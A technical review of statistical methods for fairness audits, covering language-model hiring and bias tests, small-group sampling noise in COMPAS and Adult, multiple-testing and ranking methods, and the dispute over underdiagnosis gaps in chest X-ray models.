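In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) checked whether effects on hiring decisions depend on how a researcher words the résumés. They used a language model to write two versions of each of about 1,336 résumés, one with a feature such as a woman's name or fluent Spanish and one without it. A second model, Gemma 3 12B, then decided whether to interview the candidate. They tested nine features and regenerated the résumés with three seeds.

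Every effect kept its sign across all three seeds, and the standard deviation of its size averaged 0.64 percentage points. Some effects still changed considerably. For example, one description of female gender raised the interview rate by 2.0 points with two seeds but by only 0.2 points with the third.

The seeds changed only the wording of the résumé versions. The underlying résumés stayed the same and Gemma ran at temperature zero, so the check didn't test how much the results vary with the choice of applicants or with randomness in Gemma's answers. If 20% of the résumé pairs led to different decisions, the minimum detectable difference with this many pairs would be about 3.4 points, and all 27 estimates were smaller than that. Agreement between the seeds therefore shows that the results don't depend much on the wording, but not that the estimates would keep the same signs for other applicants.

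A separate check ran the whole search for biases in loan decisions five times, each with a different seed. All five runs found a preference for women, two also found a preference for ethnic minorities, and none found the opposite of either preference.

### Ten tests that rank models differently

In *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking*, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) ran ten tests of gender bias in occupations on ten leading language models. Eight tests detected bias. On the other two, the models almost always gave neutral answers. Guey and colleagues then asked whether the eight tests agreed on which models were most biased.

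They measured agreement with Kendall's W, which compares any number of rankings at once, while Kendall's tau compares two. Suppose m tests each rank n models. Add up the ranks that each model receives, and let S be the sum of the squared differences between these totals and their average. If there are no ties, then

W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n)).

W is 1 if all the rankings are identical and 0 if every model has the same rank total. For example, if two tests rank three models A, B, C and a third ranks them A, C, B, the rank totals are 3, 7 and 8. Their average is 6, so S is 9 + 1 + 4 = 14, and W is 12 × 14 / (9 × 24), or 0.78. Unrelated rankings from m tests give an average W of 1/m, which is 0.125 for eight tests.

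Guey and colleagues found a W of 0.07 (p = 0.83) across nine models, excluding Claude Sonnet 4 because it refused to choose between job candidates in one test. W had to exceed 0.23 to be significant, so the result rules out strong agreement but not weak agreement.

Tests can all detect bias and still rank the models differently, because detecting bias requires less precision than ranking models. If every model's true score is between 0.5 and 0.6 and each measurement has an error of about 0.1, bias is easy to detect, but the order of the models is mostly chance. These tests had 12 to 40 questions each. When Guey and colleagues split each test's questions in half, the two halves ranked the models somewhat similarly for only a few tests. They estimate that one test would need about 250 questions instead of 40 to rank these models reliably.

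The tests may also measure different behaviour. Mistral Large showed the strongest male stereotypes of all the models when inventing descriptions of people and when interpreting pronouns, but it showed no preference for either gender when choosing between two candidates.

To separate the two explanations, Guey and colleagues added six weaker models, which should have been easier to tell apart. The reliability of the test with invented descriptions rose from 0.39 to 0.71, but the tests still ranked the models differently. Guey and colleagues conclude that the tests probably measure different things. This control is weaker than it seems, because other tests remained unreliable. Two of them had reliabilities of 0.22 and 0.13, so they would correlate at only about √(0.22 × 0.13), or 0.17, even if they measured the same thing.

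The direction of the bias is better evidence for their conclusion. On a scale from −1 (favouring women) to 1 (favouring men), the average was −0.37 when models had to choose a candidate and 0.57 when they described people freely. Both averages kept their sign in every bootstrap resample of the questions.

Kendall's W here compares rankings of models, not groups, so a low value does not show whether a particular model treats women or men worse. The difference in direction does concern groups, so an auditor's choice of test can decide which group appears favoured.

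Repeating one test cannot reveal such a disagreement, because every repetition uses the same kind of question. In *BiAxisBias*, Gan, Dong and Li (2026) found that three wordings of a question produced different answers in 10.5% of cases, compared with 6.3% for three identical requests. Across four task formats, 9 of 28 pairs of models changed order.

Audit results also depend on how the audit signals a user's group. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, signalled race through names, dialect, earlier conversations or an explicit statement. When asked for legal advice, GPT-5.2 gave black users more favourable answers than white users with some of these signals and less favourable answers with others. An audit that used only names would have found almost no average difference, however often it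 repeated the requests.

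## Small groups in COMPAS, Adult and hospital audits: real difference or sampling noise?

Suppose an auditor tests a model on ten groups of 50 people, and its true error rate is 20% in every group. Each observed rate has a standard error of √(0.20 × 0.80/50), or 5.7 points. The highest and lowest of ten values from a bell curve are 3.08 standard deviations apart on average, so the auditor should expect a gap of about 17 points between the highest and lowest observed rates, such as 12% and 29%, even though the true rates are equal.

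The same effect inflated the apparent bias in the job-applicant tests with six names. The researchers could measure the noise in those tests by repeating each request, but an auditor with one set of defendants or patients has to estimate it from the size of each group.

### Measures of spread that come out too large

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, examined six ways of summarising differences among many groups, including the gap between the highest and lowest rates, their ratio, and the variance across groups. All six overstated the true differences in simulations that divided about 5,000 people into 5 to 150 groups.

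Sampling noise also distorts comparisons between characteristics. If 5,000 people fall into 15 equal age groups, and the true error rate is 20% everywhere, the expected gap between the highest and lowest observed rates is about 8 points. If the same people fall into 40 equal language groups, the expected gap is about 15 points. A developer who compared the two gaps would think the model had a bigger problem with language than with age.

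For the variance, the size of the error is known exactly:

expected observed variance = true variance + average squared standard error.

Lum and colleagues therefore subtract the average squared standard error from the observed variance. In the example with ten groups, the true variance is 0 and the expected observed variance is 0.0032 (a standard deviation of 5.7 points). The subtraction removes this excess on average. William Cochran introduced the correction in 1954, and researchers who combine medical or psychological studies use it to judge whether the results differ by more than chance. The subtraction can give a negative number, which a variance can't be, so analysts usually replace it with zero. This brings back a little of the upward error when the groups are equal.

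An ordinary bootstrap of the corrected figure counts the noise twice. A group's observed rate already differs from its true rate by chance, and resampling the group's members adds a second random error around the observed rate. If μ is the true rate and n the size of the group, the resampled rate has a variance of

2μ(1−μ)/n − μ(1−μ)/n².

In the example this is 0.0063, almost twice the original 0.0032. Subtracting the noise once leaves about 0.003, so the bootstrap would give a standard deviation of nearly 6 points even though the ten groups are identical. Lum and colleagues subtract both parts of the noise. They checked the resulting 95% intervals on 1,000 simulated datasets with 100 groups each.

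| True rates | Group sizes | Intervals containing the true variance: no correction | One correction | Two corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 80% | equal | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |
| All 80% | unequal | 0% | 0% | 99.3% |
| From 10% to 90% | equal | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |
| From 10% to 90% | unequal | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

They also tried the method on a model trained on the Adult data. The test set had roughly 14,650 people, but only about 15 of them were over 85. Without the corrections, the intervals indicated that the true positive rate varied between racial groups and between age groups. With both corrections, the intervals included zero.

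The model may still be unfair despite that result, because one very small group can hide real differences between large ones. Suppose four groups have rates with a standard error of 1 point and a fifth has a standard error of 20. The average squared standard error is (4 × 1² + 20²)/5, or about 81, equivalent to a standard deviation of 9 points. If the true rates in the four large groups are 60%, 60%, 70% and 70%, the 10-point gaps are about seven times their standard error, but noise from the fifth group would probably hide them in the overall variance. An auditor who uses this summary should also compare the large groups directly.

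### A test that adapts to the size of the group

For each group, *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) compares the selection rate with that of everyone else and tests whether chance could explain the gap. Many audits instead flag any gap beyond a fixed limit, such as 10 percentage points in either direction, regardless of the group's size.

Another common approach multiplies a group's gap by its share of the population. A 50-point gap in a group with 1% of the people then scores 0.5, less than the score of 1 for a 2-point gap in a group with half the people. On COMPAS and Adult, no single cut-off on this score separated the statistically significant gaps from the others.

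The size-adaptive test counts the selected and unselected people inside and outside the group. If all four counts are at least 30, it divides the gap in selection rates by its standard error, using essentially the formula given at the start of this report, and rejects equality if the result is above 1.96 or below -1.96. Otherwise, it uses a Bayesian method that adds one to each count, as Barrainkua and colleagues do, draws many sets of plausible selection rates, and calculates the gap for each set. It then rejects equality if the middle 95% of these gaps excludes zero.

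The results for four groups in Adult, in percentage points, show why small groups need a separate method.

| Group | People | Large-group interval | Bootstrap interval | Bayesian interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Girls under 18, race recorded as "Other" | 2 | −20.4 to −19.2 | −20.4 to −19.2 | −19.0 to 48.8 |
| Asian or Pacific Islander men over 65 | 12 | −27.1 to 4.1 | −20.3 to 7.3 | −17.6 to 17.6 |
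| White women over 65 | 210 | −18.2 to −12.3 | −17.8 to −11.8 | −17.4 to −11.5 |
| Black people | 1,522 | −13.0 to −9.7 | −13.0 to −9.8 | −12.7 to −9.7 |

The model selected neither of the two girls, so their observed selection rate is 0% and the formula gives a standard error of zero for that rate. The resulting interval is very narrow even though it is based on almost no information. The bootstrap has the same fault, because resampling two unselected people always gives two unselected people.

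The Bayesian interval is more realistic, but half of its evidence about these girls comes from two imaginary people the method adds to their group. When Ferrara and colleagues used the training data to set the starting assumption instead, one version of the interval shrank to between −24 and 4 points. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* accepts that Bayesian models may estimate such measures more accurately, but prefers confidence intervals because they allow a different kind of statistical and ethical evaluation. The choice hardly matters for groups larger than a few dozen people. The exact switching point also matters little. Across all groups and splits in Adult, the test found 1,098 violations when it switched at 10 and 1,097 when it switched at 30.

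Ferrara and colleagues trained a model on each of 20 random splits of COMPAS. For one small group, the 10-point limit flagged a violation in about half of the splits, while the size-adaptive test flagged none. For a larger group, the fixed limit was similarly inconsistent, but the test flagged a violation in every split. On Adult, the test also detected a gap that stayed below 10 points in one large group. For another Adult group, the results of both methods varied with the split.

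Consistently finding no gap in the small group is weaker evidence for the test than it seems, because a test with little chance of detecting a gap will almost always find none, whether or not the gap is real. The repeated detection in the larger group is more informative, although the 20 test sets shared many people.

Some groups are too small for any result to count as evidence of harm. If a model rejects half of all people, at least nine members of a group of ten must be rejected before the test finds a disadvantage. If the model rejects 90% of people, the test can't find a disadvantage in a group of fewer than 35, even if every member is rejected. The probability that 35 people drawn at random would all be rejected is 0.9³⁵, or about 2.5%, and it is higher for smaller groups.

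Very large groups have the opposite problem. Even a small gap can be statistically significant, because the test is only for a difference from zero. With 10,000 people in each group and selection rates near 50%, a gap of 1.4 percentage points is significant. An auditor who would tolerate a gap that small should instead test whether the gap exceeds a chosen tolerance.

### Testing many groups at once

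An auditor who tests 20 independent groups at the 5% level has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm when all the groups are equal. The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% by the number of tests, but this misses many real differences. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict and limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false alarms among the flagged groups.

The procedure sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that is no greater than its position times 5%/m. It flags the group with that p-value and every group before it. Suppose five groups have p-values of 0.004, 0.015, 0.028, 0.045 and 0.30. The limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the procedure flags the first three groups. Using 5%/5, or 0.01, as the limit for every group would flag only the first.

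*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) applies this procedure to gaps in true positive rates for groups formed from race, sex, age and similar characteristics. Averaged over ten splits, about 27 of 35 groups in COMPAS had a significant gap, compared with 61 of 221 in Adult and 0.3 of 31 in German Credit. Sampling noise is therefore unlikely to explain most of the COMPAS gaps. But these are not 27 separate findings, because the groups overlap. Black men under 25, for example, are also counted in the groups for men and for black defendants.

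Shuffling the group labels, as Morla and colleagues did in their hiring tests, also works for the best-to-worst gap. In this permutation test, the p-value is the share of shuffles in which the largest gap is at least as big as the observed one. In the opening example, the shuffled data would also have gaps of about 17 points, so a gap of that size would not be statistically significant. For true and false positive rates, the labels have to be shuffled separately among people who had the outcome and people who did not. Otherwise the shuffling would also erase differences in base rates, which these measures are meant to set aside.

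*KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026) combines the two methods in a tool for auditing hospital risk models. The tool was tested on synthetic patients, so the results show how the audit behaves, not how hospitals treat patients. For each of 16 diseases, the researchers generated cohorts of 12,000 patients and compared groups defined by 15 characteristics, such as income, race and age. They pooled the test patients from three cohorts per disease and shuffled the labels 5,000 times within each outcome and cohort. They then applied the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to the comparisons across diseases and characteristics.

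They measured fairness by equalized odds. The true positive rate in that measure depends only on patients who have the disease, so the table also shows how many patients in the smallest group have it.

| Characteristic | Average gap | Patients with the disease in the smallest group | Minimum detectable difference | Diseases with a significant gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race and insurance combined | 70 points | 3 | over 100 points | not tested |
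| Area deprivation | 54 points | 7 | 67 points | 16 of 16 |
| Race | 27 points | 9 | 60 points | 11 of 16 |
| Food security | 19 points | 123 | 16 points | 16 of 16 |
| Age | 11 points | 30 | 33 points | 0 of 16 |
| Disability | 10 points | 112 | 17 points | 16 of 16 |
| Sex | 3 points | 149 | 15 points | 0 of 16 |

The gap by race was larger than the gap by food security but was significant for fewer diseases, because the smallest racial group had so few sick patients. Across the 15 characteristics, the size of the gap had a rank correlation of 0.56 with the number of significant results. Dividing each gap by its minimum detectable difference raised the correlation to 0.78, as expected, because that ratio is close to the statistic in a conventional significance test.

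### Bounds that hold for every group

*Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2023) constructs bounds on how large each group's gap might be, which a list of significant groups doesn't show. The bounds are all correct at once with a chosen probability, such as 95%, so an auditor can look through every group and report whichever ones stand out without invalidating the guarantee. *Targeted Learning for Inference on Data Fairness* notes that the bounds can be used to flag groups for which a model performs badly and to certify groups for which its performance is acceptable.

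The basic method is to bootstrap the test set, measure how far each group's resampled gap lies from its observed gap, and keep the largest deviation across groups in each resample. The safety margin is the 95th percentile of these largest deviations. This doesn't count the noise twice, because the distance between resampled and observed gaps approximates the distance between observed and true gaps.

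Gaps for small groups fluctuate most, so a single margin wide enough for them would make the bounds for large groups almost useless. Measuring deviations in standard errors helps when every group is reasonably large. For ten independent groups, the margin then rises from 1.96 to about 2.8 standard errors, which would widen each group's interval in the opening example from 11 points in either direction to 16. But a standard error calculated from a handful of people is unreliable, and Cherian and Candès point out that standard large-sample methods, including the ordinary bootstrap, can fail when some groups are very small.

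### Empirical likelihood and the COMPAS predictive value

*Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* avoids resampling. It gives each tested person a weight, starting with equal weights, and asks how far these must shift before the data agree with a proposed rate. Suppose a model is wrong about 10 of 50 people and the auditor wonders whether the true error rate could be 30%. Each error then needs a weight of 0.03 instead of 0.02, and each correct prediction a weight of 0.0175. The likelihood ratio statistic, minus twice the logarithm of the product of all the new weights divided by the old ones, is

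−2 × (10 × ln(0.03/0.02) + 40 × ln(0.0175/0.02)) = 2.6.

This statistic is below 3.84, the usual 5% limit for one rate, so 30% remains plausible. For 35%, the statistic is 5.4, so we can rule that rate out.

In simulations with 2,000 to 8,000 records, the method's 95% regions contained the true values 94% to 95% of the time, compared with 89% to 93% for a bootstrap. With two groups and 4,000 records, 2,000 repetitions took less than a minute instead of 35 minutes, and a simplified version took under a second. But the simulations covered numerical prediction errors in groups of at least 200, so they don't show that the method works for groups of 50.

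The paper's COMPAS result also needs a correction. It reports that the positive predictive value was between 1.8 and 5.8 points higher for black defendants than for white defendants, which would count against the company's claim of predictive parity. But a margin of 2 points is what we would expect for a single rate near 60% among the 2,174 defendants in the analysis. The interval seems to treat the white defendants' rate as exactly known, although it also comes from a sample. Even if the 2,174 were split equally between the groups, the margin for the difference would be about 4 points, and the interval would run from roughly 0 to 8 points, which is borderline evidence at best.

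The same problem affects groups, such as black men under 25, that the method flags by comparing them with white defendants. The method's guarantee on false discoveries also applies only when the groups don't overlap and the reference rate is known in advance.

### Which group is worst served?

Significant gaps between groups don't by themselves establish a full ranking. Mogstad, Romano, Shaikh and Wilhelm developed confidence sets for ranks, which list every position a group could plausibly hold. They applied the method to neighbourhoods ranked by social mobility and countries ranked by school achievement, but it also works for false positive rates.

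*Opportunity-Sensitive Social Welfare* (2026) describes how to find the range of ranks each group could hold. The analyst calculates an interval for the difference between each pair of groups, with the intervals wide enough to be correct simultaneously. If an interval excludes zero, one group is clearly worse served than the other. The *k* groups are ranked from 1, the worst served, to *k*. If *a* groups are clearly worse served than a given group and *b* are clearly better served, that group's rank lies between *a* + 1 and *k* − *b*.

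Suppose the false positive rates are 40% in group A, 25% in group B and 23% in group C, each measured on 400 people. Dividing a 5% significance level equally among the three pairwise comparisons gives each difference a margin of 2.39 standard errors.

| Comparison | Difference | Simultaneous interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A minus B | 15 points | 7 to 23 | A is worse served |
| A minus C | 17 points | 9 to 25 | A is worse served |
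| B minus C | 2 points | −5 to 9 | order unknown |

Group A therefore has rank 1, while B and C could each have rank 2 or 3. If the true rates match the observed ones, about a quarter of fresh samples would put C below B. Kendall's tau would drop sharply in those samples, from 1 to 0.33, even though A would remain the worst-served group in practically all of them. Unlike tau, the rank sets show which part of the ranking is uncertain.

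They also avoid the problem Hall and Miller found with bootstrapped rankings, because they rely on intervals for the differences and allow ties. However, the sets can be wide. In the opening example, two of the ten groups would have to differ by about 25 points before the analyst could order them, so every group would usually have a rank set of 1 to 10.

*csranks* (2024) describes a software package that can produce a set for one group's rank, sets for all groups' ranks at once, or a list of groups that might be among the best few. An auditor can reverse the scale to list the groups that might be among the worst. If the auditor chose a group because it came last in the data, the sets for all ranks at once are safer, because a set for a single rank assumes that the group was chosen beforehand.

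### What a non-significant gap leaves open

In the KAISEN audit, the age gap of 11 points was not significant for any of the 16 diseases. That could mean that the model treats age groups equally or that the audit had too few patients to detect a difference. Roy and colleagues therefore report the minimum detectable difference beside each gap. For a test at the 5% level that should find a real difference four times out of five, they calculate it as

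2.8 × √(2 × 0.3 × 0.7/n),

where n is the number of patients with the disease in the smallest group and 0.3 is an assumed true positive rate. With 30 such patients the result is 33 points, three times the observed gap.

This figure is probably too high, because the formula assumes an equally small comparison group and the patient counts seem to cover only one of the three cohorts pooled in the significance test. That would help explain how the 10-point disability gap could be significant for every disease when the stated minimum was 17. Allowing for the pooling lowers the minimum for age to about 19 points, and a much larger comparison group would lower it to about 14. Both are still above the observed age gap of 11 points, so the audit could easily have missed a real gap of that size.

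*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* simulates a model with a true positive rate of 85% for a large reference group and 70% for smaller groups. The 15-point gap was statistically significant in 9% of runs when a small group had 5 people with a positive outcome, 52% when it had 30, and 95% when it had 120. An auditor who took a non-significant gap to mean no gap would have cleared the model in most of the runs with 5 such people.

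To show that two groups are treated nearly equally, an auditor needs an equivalence test, which assumes the gap is too large unless there is enough evidence against that. The auditor first sets the largest acceptable gap, for example 5 points, and concludes that the groups are equivalent only if the whole confidence interval for the gap lies between −5 and 5. Equivalence tests conventionally use a 90% interval, because each of the two limits is tested at the 5% level, but the examples below use stricter 95% intervals.

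| Interval for the gap, in points | Significantly different from zero? | Conclusion with a 5-point tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| 7 to 17 | yes | larger than the tolerance |
| 1 to 4 | yes | real, but within the tolerance |
| −3 to 3 | no | within the tolerance |
| −2 to 18 | no | unresolved |

If both groups have true rates of 25%, an equivalence test with a 5-point margin needs about 1,300 people in each group's denominator to pass 80% of the time. With only 50 in each, the test will almost never pass, because the 90% confidence interval for the difference extends about 14 points in either direction.

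The test in *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* has a similar tolerance range but starts from the opposite assumption, that the gap is acceptable unless there is enough evidence that it isn't. A developer could therefore pass by testing very few people.

*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* recommends treating a group without a significant gap as unresolved. Auditors would report the raw gap, its interval, the number of people and the minimum detectable difference, and then consider collecting more data or pooling similar groups. However, pooling black women over 60 with all women over 60 could hide the difference that prompted the audit.

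When someone suspects harm to a group too small to test, the paper advises examining which features the system uses, how group membership could affect them, and what the organisation's records show about its practice. For example, if a hospital's model uses past spending as a proxy for medical need, an auditor can ask whether a small group has low spending because of poor access to care. The answer would not measure the group's error rate, but it could justify changing the model before enough patients had been harmed for the gap to be statistically significant.

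## Chest X-ray models: a stable group ranking whose meaning is disputed

Public collections of chest X-rays contain hundreds of thousands of images, so sampling noise matters less than in audits of small groups. *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) used three collections to identify which patients a model is most likely to label healthy when they are ill. Much of the group ranking was stable, but researchers still disagree about whether this ranking shows that the models are biased.

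### Three collections and five training runs

| Collection | Source | Images | Patients | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | a Boston hospital, 2011–2016 | 371,858 | 65,079 | 36,421 |
| CheXpert | Stanford Hospital, 2002–2017 | 223,648 | 64,740 | 22,274 |
| ChestX-ray14 | the US National Institutes of Health, 1992–2015 | 112,120 | 30,805 | 6,373 |

Software extracted the labels from radiologists' reports. An image counts as "no finding" if none of the listed diseases has a positive label. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues trained a neural network to predict all the labels and applied one decision threshold to all patients. They defined the underdiagnosis rate as the false positive rate for "no finding", which is the share of images with a recorded disease that the model labels as healthy.

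The researchers trained the network five times on each dataset, using different random seeds, and reported averages with 95% intervals. The data split stayed the same, so the intervals reflect only training variance. They also combined the three datasets into a fourth and repeated the experiment. The groups with the highest underdiagnosis rates are listed below.

| | MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert | ChestX-ray14 | Pooled |
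|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | women | women | men | women |
| Age | under 20 | 20–40 | over 80 | under 20 |
| Age, women only | under 20 | 20–40 | under 20 | under 20 |

In MIMIC-CXR, the only dataset in the study with race and insurance data, rates were also higher for Black and Hispanic patients and for patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. The pooled result adds little independent support, because 90% of its test images come from the two datasets whose results for sex already agreed.

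The age result in ChestX-ray14 could easily be noise. Going by the group's share of the collection, the test set has about 64 images of people over 80. The paper lists 37 of them as "no finding", which leaves roughly 27 with a recorded disease, and a rate of 30% among so few images has a standard error of about 9 points. Small numbers are a less convincing explanation for the reversal between men and women, since each sex has thousands of test images. But this collection, unlike the others, comes from a research hospital that selects patients for the illnesses it studies. It also covers fewer of the same diseases, and its creators used different labelling software.

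### The same group last in every test

Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection*, studied the same type of network using data on race for both MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert. They chose a threshold at which the model labelled 20% of all images with a recorded disease as healthy, then tested each model on both collections. The published version, *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (2023), gives these underdiagnosis rates.

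| Tested on | Trained on | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | CheXpert | 20% | 20% | 23% |
| CheXpert | MIMIC-CXR | 20% | 19% | 23% |
| MIMIC-CXR | MIMIC-CXR | 19% | 17% | 25% |
| MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert | 19% | 19% | 25% |

This finding is stable. Black patients have the highest rate in all four tests, the bootstrap intervals for Black and white patients never overlap, and two hospitals collected the data separately. On MIMIC-CXR, a confidence set for ranks would probably contain only one rank for Black patients.

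The evidence from CheXpert is weaker than its intervals make it look, because the 2,746 test images of Black patients come from only 879 people. The gap of 3 points is about 3.4 standard errors if the images are independent, but about 1.9 if the model always gets all of a person's images right or all of them wrong. The ranking by sex was less stable than the ranking by race. On MIMIC-CXR the rates were 21% for women and 19% for men, but on CheXpert both were 20%.

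### How the gap could arise without a biased model

In *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis by machine learning*, Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) argue that the experiment cannot show whether the models are biased, because the groups differ in age, in how often they have each disease, and possibly in how accurate their labels are. They do not claim that the models are fair.

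Age differences alone could produce a gap between racial groups. Suppose a model labels 30% of ill patients under 40 as healthy and 18% of older ones, regardless of race. If 10% of ill patients are under 40 in one racial group and 40% are in another, the groups' overall rates are 19.2% and 22.8%, a gap of 3.6 points, even though patients of the same age are equally likely to be mislabeled in both groups. Black patients are younger on average in both CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR.

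Disease rates affect the underdiagnosis rate less directly, because it is calculated only among people with a recorded disease. But a model can learn that patients with certain characteristics are usually healthy and give all of them higher "no finding" scores, including those who are sick. In CheXpert, 21% of images of Black women under 40 are "no finding", compared with 15% for white women under 40 and 7% for white women over 40.

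With a single threshold, such a shift in scores changes the rates of both missed disease and false positives. On MIMIC-CXR, the model missed more disease in Black patients but correctly recognised 80% of their healthy images, compared with 75% for white patients. The true positive rate minus the false positive rate was 55 percentage points for both groups. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had interpreted the same pattern as evidence of selective underdiagnosis, since random noise would have increased both kinds of error. Glocker and colleagues say that the model performs differently for these groups, not necessarily worse. The two readings are compatible, because the model can separate ill from healthy patients equally well in both groups while the shared threshold misses more illness in one of them.

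Incorrect labels are harder to deal with. Suppose 400 of 1,000 patients in a group are ill, but doctors recorded a disease in only 320. A model that reproduces the doctors' labels gets a perfect score, although it misses 80 ill patients. A model that correctly identifies all 400 is marked wrong on 80 of them. Random splitting puts the same kind of labelling errors in the training and test data, so the test can make the biased model look better than the accurate one.

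However, if these labels miss diagnoses, an accurate model tested against them would appear to raise too many false alarms of disease. The groups with high underdiagnosis rates had fewer false alarms than other groups, so missed diagnoses in the records cannot explain the pattern if the model is otherwise accurate.

Labelling errors in the opposite direction could explain some of the gap. Compared with radiologists, CheXpert's labelling software had an F1 score of only 0.76 for "no finding" (a perfect score is 1). Suppose software wrongly records a disease for 10% of healthy patients of every race, and 38% of Black and 29% of white patients are healthy, which are the recorded shares in MIMIC-CXR. About 5.8% of the Black patients with a recorded disease would then be healthy, and 3.9% of the white patients. A perfect model would label all of them as healthy, but the audit would count them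 as underdiagnosed and report a gap of about 2 percentage points.

### What remained after matching

Glocker and colleagues tested the explanations based on age and disease rates by resampling the test images with replacement until the racial groups were equally large and had similar ages and disease rates. They then recalculated the same models' error rates. The arrows show the change from the original test set to the matched one.

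| Error | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease labelled as healthy, CheXpert | 20% → 20% | 20% → 20% | 23% → 20% |
| Disease labelled as healthy, MIMIC-CXR | 19% → 20% | 17% → 19% | 25% → 21% |
| Missed pleural effusion, CheXpert | 23% → 22% | 22% → 20% | 29% → 28% |
| Missed pleural effusion, MIMIC-CXR | 16% → 15% | 16% → 18% | 21% → 20% |

Matching removed the gap in underdiagnosis between Black and white patients on CheXpert and reduced it from 6 points to about 1 on MIMIC-CXR. Differences in age and disease therefore seem to explain most of the gap. They do not explain the gap for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), which the models missed 5 or 6 points more often in Black patients before and after matching.

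The intervals for the matched results are narrower than the data justify, so they can't settle whether the last point on MIMIC-CXR is real. For Asian patients in that collection, the interval shrank from 15–19% to 18–19%, even though matching reused existing images and added no new ones. Glocker and colleagues acknowledge that matching also doesn't correct labels that are wrong more often in one group than in another.

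A gap that disappears after matching can still harm people. If a hospital's Black patients are younger and a model misses more disease in young people, a larger share of ill Black patients than of other ill patients will go untreated. The original test set measures that outcome if its labels are right. The matched test set is better for finding the cause, and here it suggests that developers should work on errors in younger patients.

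### The authors' defence

Mukherjee, Shen and Liu published a second critique, *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias*, in *Nature Medicine* in 2022. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues answered both critiques in the same journal that year. In their original paper, they had already defended several of the disputed choices.

On disease rates, they argued that a model that misses illness more often in Black patients disadvantages them even if it does so because fewer of them are ill. They accepted that using a separate threshold for each group could easily equalise underdiagnosis rates, but said this could create large gaps in false alarms. It would also require knowing each patient's group, and reliable thresholds are hard to set for small groups. These are good reasons to care about the measured gap whatever its cause.

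Their position on labels is less well supported. They wrote that the labelling software could be a large source of bias and that its accuracy in different groups was unknown. They also suspected that the labels reflected doctors' underdiagnosis of the same groups and that the models amplified it. This is plausible, but testing it requires more reliable labels, such as new readings by several radiologists or confirmed clinical outcomes.

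### Newer models and other thresholds

Large gaps persist in newer models. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025) reports that underdiagnosis rates on MIMIC-CXR differed by about 20 points between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40. Each group had more than 25,000 cases, so sampling noise is very unlikely to explain a gap that large.

Studies from 2026 suggest that thresholds strongly affect the differences between groups but don't fully explain them. *Who Gets Missed in the Tail?* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) kept a model's scores for rare diseases unchanged and chose new thresholds to help the worst-served group. On MIMIC-CXR, the share of cases missed fell from 95% to 88% in the worst-served racial group and from 90% to 82% in the worst-served insurance group, but alerts tripled from 6.4 to 19.3 per 100 X-ray studies. In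 a smaller collection, a different training objective changed which sex was worst served, but the test set had only 56 positive labels for rare diseases, and half of its images lacked usable information on sex.

Gupta, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models*, used AUROC, the probability that a model gives a random patient with a disease a higher score than a random patient without it. AUROC does not depend on a threshold, so thresholds cannot cause gaps in it. On a MIMIC-CXR test set balanced across groups, gaps remained for eight labels and three ways of adapting one large image model. The most accurate adaptation narrowed the racial gaps for lung lesions but had consistently larger ones for pneumonia. Some of the differences between adaptations may still come from training variance, which the study's bootstrap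 intervals do not include.

### Errors that every repetition shares

The gap measured in run *r* has three parts:

measured gap = true gap + shared error + random error in run *r*.

Averaging more runs reduces only the random error. Suppose the true gap is zero, faulty labels add 2 points to the measured gap in every run, and the measurements vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1 point. The 95% interval would typically be about 1.1 to 2.9 points after five runs and 1.8 to 2.2 after a hundred, so more runs would make the researcher more confident in a gap that does not exist.

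CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR come from different hospitals, so their agreement on the group ranking is good evidence that the ranking isn't due to chance. But both datasets have labels from the same kind of software, and in both the Black patients are younger. The agreement is therefore much weaker evidence that the ranking isn't due to the labels or the age difference. To test for a shared error, researchers have to change its suspected source, as Glocker and colleagues did when they matched the groups.

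With language models, researchers can change the group that a text indicates and keep the rest of the text the same, as in the hiring and pain-treatment audits described earlier. Wang and Song tested four models in *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) on HateCheck, a published set of 3,728 hateful and harmless statements. One model, GLM-5.3-Flash, wrongly flagged 10.4% of the harmless statements about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. Wang and Song set the temperature to zero, so sending the same statements again would probably have given almost the same gap.

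The statements differed between groups. Of the 13 harmless statements about Black people that the model flagged, 8 contained slurs that members of the group use about themselves, and HateCheck has such items for only some groups. Wang and Song therefore repeated the comparison with 421 sentence templates that HateCheck fills in for all seven groups. From each group's error rate, they subtracted the average rate of the other six on the same templates. The excess for Black people fell to 3.6 points (95% interval 0.2 to 7.8), or only three or four of the 96 harmless templates. These templates contain no reclaimed slurs, so such slurs cannot explain the remaining excess.

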